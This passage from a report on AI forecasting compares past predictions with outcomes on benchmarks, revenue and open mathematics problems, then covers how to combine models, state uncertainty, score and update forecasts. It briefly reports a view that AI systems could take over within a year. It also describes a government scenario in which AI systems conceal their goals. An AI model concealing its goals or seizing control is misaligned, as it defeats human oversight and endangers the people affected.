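| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 89 months |

All three groups expected a doubling time of roughly seven months, which METR had found for models since 2019, although in January METR had published a figure of 4.3 months for models since 2023. They then expected growth to slow sharply. Some may have thought that METR would run out of long tasks, but that does not seem to explain why the public's date was as late as 2037. Others probably answered each question separately, without checking whether the two answers were consistent.

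On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon had passed six hours by the autumn, so eight hours is probably months away.

### Forecasts against results

| Forecast | Who made it | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | 40% | 40.7% |
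| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Most of LEAP's panel | Below 32% | 94% by September |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts, superforecasters and public | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | $16 billion a year | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion a year | $100 billion by July |
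| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The two FrontierMath forecasts show how much a forecast can depend on who makes it. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest's volunteers predicted the score for the end of that year almost exactly. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and predicted 32% for the end of 2026, a higher score than most of the panel predicted. Most of the panel therefore expected a lower score at the end of 2026 than the volunteers had expected at the end of 2025, even though the panel had more months of evidence. Only 23% of LEAP's experts predicted that models would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030.

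LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, were also too low. Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above the average in every group, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Models overtook the median expert's forecast soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

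The researchers' largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, their median estimate was that AI would take about 30 years to solve an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list, which has seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize for each. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, less than two years later, in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both, along with the Erdős unit distance conjecture, as long-standing problems solved with substantial help from AI.

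LEAP's experts were closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. Events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen, but Todd also identifies a mistaken assumption behind the forecast, which was that there would be a larger gap between solving very hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

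AI companies' revenue grew faster than even some very bullish forecasters expected. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Across all the scenario's predictions, however, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace.

### Right, or too bullish

AI Digest's volunteers overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 88% when the best model reached 80.9%. Some had reasoned that scores usually climb quickly towards the ceiling once they pass the middle. Epoch AI found their arguments sound and couldn't explain why the score ended up lower. The volunteers underestimated the scores on two other tests, predicting 60% on OSWorld (the result was 72.6%) and 62% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (the result was 82%). Some had expected companies to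 avoid reporting high Cybench scores in case they attracted scrutiny.

They overestimated public attention to AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. A few had predicted more than 5%, partly because they expected AI to disrupt the job market.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The volunteers gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Forecasters usually score such answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the result, counting yes as 1. The volunteers scored 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Three questions are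 a very small sample, but there is no sign in these results of skill at predicting dangerous capabilities.

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd notes that they were right. They deserve only modest credit, because predicting little change is usually correct over two years but would be much less reliable over ten. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

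### Why so many forecasts were low

Todd allowed for the chance that the faster progress of 2024 wouldn't last, often by choosing a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable in early 2025 but harder to justify by April 2026, when LEAP's panel was still forecasting close to the old trend.

Todd had also not thought about low benchmark scores in terms of ratios, a mistake that leads forecasters to expect slow progress just before scores rise quickly.

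An outdated figure explains roughly half of the error in the revenue forecast, measured in ratios. AI Digest told its volunteers that the three companies' revenue was $4.7 billion a year, but the figure for OpenAI came from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew faster than that, by about 4.8-fold.

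Surveys are also slow compared with AI progress. The horizon LEAP gave its panel as a starting point doubled before the survey closed. AI Impacts asked its mathematics question in 2024, and by the time it published the answers, models were already solving open problems.

Finally, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. AI Impacts found that researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person it invited, and they expected HLMI earlier. Women were about 66% as likely to respond, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. AI Impacts thinks these effects are small, and they can't explain an error of almost 30 years. Whom the organisers invite probably matters more. AI Digest's volunteers followed AI closely enough to read a newsletter about it, which may have helped them with FrontierMath. Optimism alone apparently didn't help,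 because volunteers who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better on the survey than those who expected it later.

AI systems could remove the delay because they can update a forecast every day. They now probably match superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In a similar contest on Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

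Pooling more bots made the forecasts worse. A team of all 274 lost by about 12 points, so averaging a crowd doesn't help if most of its members are poor forecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) for combining superforecasters with AI. But the Metaculus questions all resolved within months, and nobody knows whether people or bots that do well on such questions can forecast well ten years ahead.

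### Should forecasters now aim higher?

Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next change their minds. If every new piece of evidence makes someone's forecast earlier, the forecast was probably too late, and they should make it even earlier now. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents' forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and their forecast for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

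LEAP's panel has changed its views more slowly. LEAP rates a technology's importance on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast for AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small given how much models improved in those nine months, though anyone who had expected that progress had no reason to change their forecast.

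The older record is more balanced. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted dates for 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared these dates with events up to 2023 and found that the predictions, taken together, looked "just right". An analysis for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Their forecasts on AI questions were better than chance, but worse than the Metaculus average across all subjects.

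The misses since 2024 are also less independent than they look, as are company leaders' successes over the same period. FrontierMath scores, time horizons and proofs of open problems all depend on models' reasoning, and so does revenue, though less directly. To the extent that the misses share this cause, they justify a single correction rather than a separate one for each miss.

That correction should apply to the growth rate. LEAP's experts predicted an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. Starting from the same 1.5 hours but doubling every 4.3 months gives 5.8 hours, close to the 6 hours Todd predicted. Anyone who already uses the faster trend, as Todd did by the end of 2025, has made the correction and shouldn't add another. Cotra's forecast in March 2026 shows how easy it is to overcorrect.

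It is much less clear how to correct a date for AGI. If AGI were a fixed number of doublings away, the same change in growth rate would shorten the experts' 24 years to a little under 15, moving their date from 2050 to early 2041. But as Epoch AI points out, someone can expect AGI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, if they think benchmarks reveal little about the abilities that matter. High scores don't refute that view. Compute will also probably grow more slowly after 2030, and making every date proportionally earlier would ignore that slowdown.

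### From 2027 to 2040

Most individual forecasters who follow AI closely now expect it to transform research sooner than LEAP's panel does. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

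Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks many people were late to change their minds, because METR's report on Anthropic mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying about their own progress.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained a larger change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was that AI went from contest problems to famous open problems in mathematics much faster than almost anyone had predicted.

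Progress in mathematics is a strong precedent for the parts of AI research that a program can score, such as making training code run faster, but a weaker one for judgement tasks such as choosing research directions, where mistakes can take months to notice. Patel's forecast for experts in every field depends on the same progress spreading to work where feedback is even slower.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040. That is still sooner than the multi-decade timelines Erdil had been known for. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI.

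Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If that counts as full automation, Erdil's forecast implies a chance of about 10% a year until then and about 4% a year from 2029 to 2040. Erdil expects progress to take much longer if no explosion comes soon. The median alone leaves out the 20% chance of something close to what Patel expects.

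Superforecasters have been more doubtful about such an explosion. In a pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean tripling the pace. Specialists in AI forecasting gave 20%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for a world in which AI beats human researchers on month-long projects. METR's time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, about 1.8 times as fast as on the trend since 2019, when it doubled every 6.4 months (196 days). If the measure is a fair guide, progress would need to speed up only about another 1.7-fold and stay at that pace for two years.

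The widest disagreement is between LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project. The experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while the project's forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The two definitions are similar enough that wording explains little of the disagreement. Timing may explain more, since LEAP asked in the spring, before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's assessment of Anthropic. If LEAP asked the same people again now, their answers would show how much of the disagreement comes from new evidence and how much from different interpretations of the evidence.

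## Combining the evidence and stating the uncertainty

LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project give very different odds for the next few years, but a company or government that has to plan now needs a single forecast. It can average the forecasts, though the average is only useful if it accounts for how each could be wrong.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

Measurements contain noise. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which spanned a factor of 12, would have been narrower with more long tasks.

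Models also depend on parameters that nobody has measured well. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive by extrapolating the speed-up that programmers get from AI. It assumes that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. With the other estimates unchanged, a doubling time of 3.5 months would give November 2027, and a current speed-up of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, would give spring 2030.

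Even with perfect parameters, a forecaster may have chosen the wrong model. Cotra's 2020 model, Bio Anchors, estimated the compute needed for AGI from comparisons with biology. Davidson's 2023 version added a term for AI that improves itself, which better estimates of the original parameters could not have revealed. The median date for AGI moved from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

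Some events fall outside every model, such as a war that cuts off the chip supply or a law that stops large training runs. The AI Futures Project deliberately leaves out political events.

Published intervals usually cover only noise in the data and uncertainty about parameters, because a computer can simulate those. A program resamples the test results or draws each parameter from a range, runs the model thousands of times, and reports where the middle 95% of the outputs fall. Every run uses the same equations, so the interval leaves out the chance that the equations are wrong. METR's interval for the doubling time, for example, assumes that the doubling time is constant.

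Forecasters have to use their judgement to allow for wrong models and outside events. Under Halstead's settings, the chance of an Automated Coder was 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures were overconfident and cut them to 60% and 80%. The effect would have been the same if Halstead had given a 20% weight to an unspecified slower model with a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035.

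### An illustrative mixture

Suppose three models estimate the probability that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2028, with all numbers invented for this example. A "loop model", like the faster ones in "Modelling AI that speeds up AI research", gives 80%. A "trend model", like those in "Fitting the trend and extending it", gives 50%. A "cautious model", closer to the expert panel in "Asking experts, forecasters and the public", gives 15%.

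The forecaster gives each model a weight, which is the probability that it describes the world best. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the combined forecast is

0.3 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.3 × 15% = 48.5%

These weights don't come from data. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis even for deciding whether AI researchers' knowledge or superforecasters' skill should get more weight.

The three models also assume that nobody slows AI down deliberately. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, put the chance of such a delay lasting a year or more at 19%. If the chance of a slowdown is 20%, and a slowdown would cut each model's probability by 60%, the forecast falls to 48.5% × (1 − 0.2 × 0.6), or 42.7%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

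| Assumption | Range tried | Forecast | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the loop and cautious models | From 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.1 | 31% to 54% | 23 points |
| Trend model's probability | 35% to 65% | 37% to 48% | 11 points |
| Chance of deliberate slowing | 40% to 5% | 37% to 47% | 10 points |
| Cut in probability from a slowdown | 90% to 30% | 40% to 46% | 6 points |

The weights given to the loop and cautious models affect the forecast about twice as much as anything else. Finding out whether AI can accelerate its own development would therefore improve the forecast more than measuring the trend more precisely. The forecaster should report "about 43%, or 31% to 54% with other reasonable weights", since 42.7% alone looks far more precise than it is.

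Models that differ mainly about speed give more similar probabilities for later dates. If the three models gave 95%, 90% and 55% for the end of 2036, the same change in weights would move their average by 16 points, compared with 26 for 2028. A one-year delay would also matter much less, though an agreement lasting most of the decade could matter most.

Slowing may also be more likely if AI takes longer to arrive, because governments then have more time to act. Oscar expects this but doesn't include the effect in an adjustment that makes the AI Futures Project's median dates for TED-AI 7 to 9 months later. This effect barely changes the forecast in the example, which becomes 43.9% if the chance of slowing is 10% under the loop model, 20% under the trend model and 30% under the cautious model.

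### Models that share their data

Agreement between models makes a forecast more reliable only if their errors are different. Suppose three models predict the same date, each with a standard error of 12 months. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 12/√3, or about 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is still 11 months. In general, n equally reliable forecasts whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

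n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here, three forecasts are worth 1.15.

In August, the AI Futures Project set the requirement for an Automated Coder in three ways, using programmers' speed-up, AI companies' revenue and METR's time horizons, and combined the results in a weighted mixture. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave basically the same answer, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence, since revenue measures something very different from time horizons. But all three methods used the same model and the same assumptions about compute, and Kokotajlo had guessed the settings for each. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing settings, but admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

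A similar problem weakens Sarma and colleagues' claim that the shift towards earlier AGI dates is a highly robust signal. They base it on agreement among surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, but survey respondents, traders and modellers see the same model releases, and often the same METR chart. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors.

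One way to avoid overcounting shared evidence is to group forecasts by their main source, then assign weights to the groups before weighting the forecasts within them. If four forecasts that rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic each give 80%, and one that doesn't gives 30%, a simple average is 70%. Giving each group half the weight lowers it to 55%. The right answer probably lies between the two, because four analyses of the same data provide more information than one.

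### Why late dates spread out

When uncertainty about the speed of progress is symmetric, uncertainty about arrival dates is skewed towards later dates. Suppose a milestone is six doublings away, and the forecaster gives equal chances to one, two or three doublings a year. The milestone then arrives in six, three or two years, so the slow case is three years later than the middle case, while the fast case is only one year earlier.

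Slower growth in compute after about 2030 would push the late scenarios even later. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog points out the odd consequence that a year of disappointing progress could leave forecasters less certain than before, because the plausible dates would span more years.

Delays from deliberate slowing are lopsided too. In Oscar's adjustment, the median delay is about four months, but a few very long delays raise the mean to about eight. A forecaster should therefore publish a median with a 10th and a 90th percentile. An average date is a poor summary, and it is undefined if there is any chance that the milestone never arrives.

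### Scenarios instead of probabilities

Some planners describe several possible futures without assigning weights, as the UK Government Office for Science does in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). For the first version, made in 2023, the office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five factors that were important and highly uncertain. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

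The 2026 version varies six factors on five-point scales: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job loss, and global cooperation. The office describes five of the 15,625 possible combinations.

| Scenario | Capability by 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows; AI beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, few job losses, most harms contained |
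| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Freely downloadable models nearly catch up, and misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Progress continues; AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | AI displaces many office workers, and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Progress accelerates; AI beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, with AI systems that conceal their goals |

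A department can test a policy against all five and look for steps that help in several. It can also add shocks, such as a safety check that fails or a leading company that falls behind permanently. This is a good way to prepare for events that no model includes.

A planner can't work out how much to spend from the scenarios alone, because the office gives no likelihoods. Suppose a preparation costs £10 million and would save £200 million in Take-Off but nothing in the other scenarios. The preparation is worth buying only if Take-Off has more than a 5% chance. Two slow scenarios, two medium ones and one fast one do not imply chances of 40%, 40% and 20%. The office added Augmented Growth partly to balance risks with opportunities, a reason unrelated to its likelihood. The European think tank CFG started from 512 combinations of nine yes-or-no questions, and says it left some out because they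 were less relevant to policy, not because they were unlikely.

Users of scenarios can reintroduce probabilities without noticing. When the UK's health department adapted the government scenarios, it treated high AI capability as a baseline and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which gave the two slow scenarios a weight of zero in that exercise.

The range of scenarios can also become outdated. In Slow Burn, AI in 2030 beats experts in fields such as software engineering and cybersecurity but is still limited at producing novel insights. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by mid-August, two months after the office published this scenario, AI agents had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. The scenarios also exclude UK government action by design. They generally assume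 that more capable AI leads to more adoption, so they are less useful for a world in which excellent AI is largely unused.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more useful but less likely. Eli Lifland discusses this trade-off in an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If a scenario has ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are correct is about 11%.

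### Scoring with the Brier rule

A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between its probability and the result, so lower is better. The table shows the scores for the three invented models and their average, before the allowance for slowing.

| Forecast | Score if the milestone arrives | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Loop model, 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Trend model, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
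| Cautious model, 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Mixture, 48.5% | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 from answering 70%, and 0.30 from answering 100%. A forecaster can't tell from a single result which model is best, so they need many questions with clear resolution criteria.

In January 2026, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence reports the results as of 13 August. AI had done two of the easier tasks, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably do a third, making a simple visual novel. There was no documented case of an AI organising a child's birthday party or making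 a coherent four-minute film. The only harder task AI came close to managing was writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. It had done the mathematics, but perhaps couldn't have written the paper unaided.

Cotra's record could look poor or excellent depending on three doubtful cases, the party, the film and the paper. If nothing changes by the end of December and the paper counts, her score will be 0.22, hardly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If AI manages the party and the film but the paper doesn't count, her score will be 0.04. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who used only 80% and 20% would average 0.16 over many questions.

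Nobody can score a 2036 forecast for another ten years, so it should come with smaller questions that resolve every year. Good scores on these questions are encouraging, but Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who is well calibrated on precise, short-term questions can still be badly calibrated on vague, long-term ones.

### Updating on a schedule

Four companies released major new models within 25 days in November and December 2025. Anyone who revised a ten-year forecast after each release would mostly have been reacting to noise. The AI Futures Project adopted quarterly revisions, which allow results to accumulate.

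How far to move depends on how noisy the new result is. Suppose the trend predicts that the next leading model will have a time horizon of 40 hours, with a standard error of half a doubling. METR then measures 160 hours, two doublings higher, with a standard error of one doubling, which is roughly what its interval for Opus 4.6 implies. The share of the surprise to accept is

0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

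The estimate therefore rises by 0.4 doublings, to 53 hours. If four models in one quarter were each that far above the trend, and their errors were independent, the estimate would double to 80 hours. If the four models were measured on the same tests, their errors would be partly shared and the estimate should rise by less.

"Using long-form writing as evidence" applied Bayes' rule to one probability, but the rule can also revise the weights of models. Suppose a new result is four times as likely under the loop model as under the cautious model, and twice as likely under the trend model as under the cautious model. The weights of the loop, trend and cautious models then change from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13, and the forecast for 2028 rises from 48.5% to 61% before the allowance for slowing.

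Milestones that arrive early don't always justify a higher forecast probability. Cotra's milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but Planned Obsolescence argues against mechanically raising the probability of an intelligence explosion in response. Cotra had chosen those tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

Large surprises can justify a revision between the scheduled dates, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. They advise against fixing the response in advance, because a threshold's significance often looks different once AI has crossed it. A forecaster can still write down beforehand which way the forecast would probably move, which makes it harder to explain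 away an unwelcome result.

| Observation | Effect on a ten-year forecast |
|---|---|
| AI designs evaluations or experiments that researchers choose to use over their colleagues' | Much earlier, since models have been weakest at this kind of judgement |
| Anthropic's progress rises well above twice its old rate, after allowing for extra compute for experiments | Earlier |
| That progress falls back to its old rate with no deliberate slowing | Later |
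| Capabilities keep rising as fast after growth in compute slows | Earlier, especially for dates in the 2030s |
| Agents' success at real work stalls for a year while test results keep rising | Later |
| The US and China agree on a limit that they can enforce | Later, by about as long as the limit is likely to last |
| A conflict stops most production of advanced chips | Later |
| A new model sets a record on a nearly saturated benchmark | Almost none |
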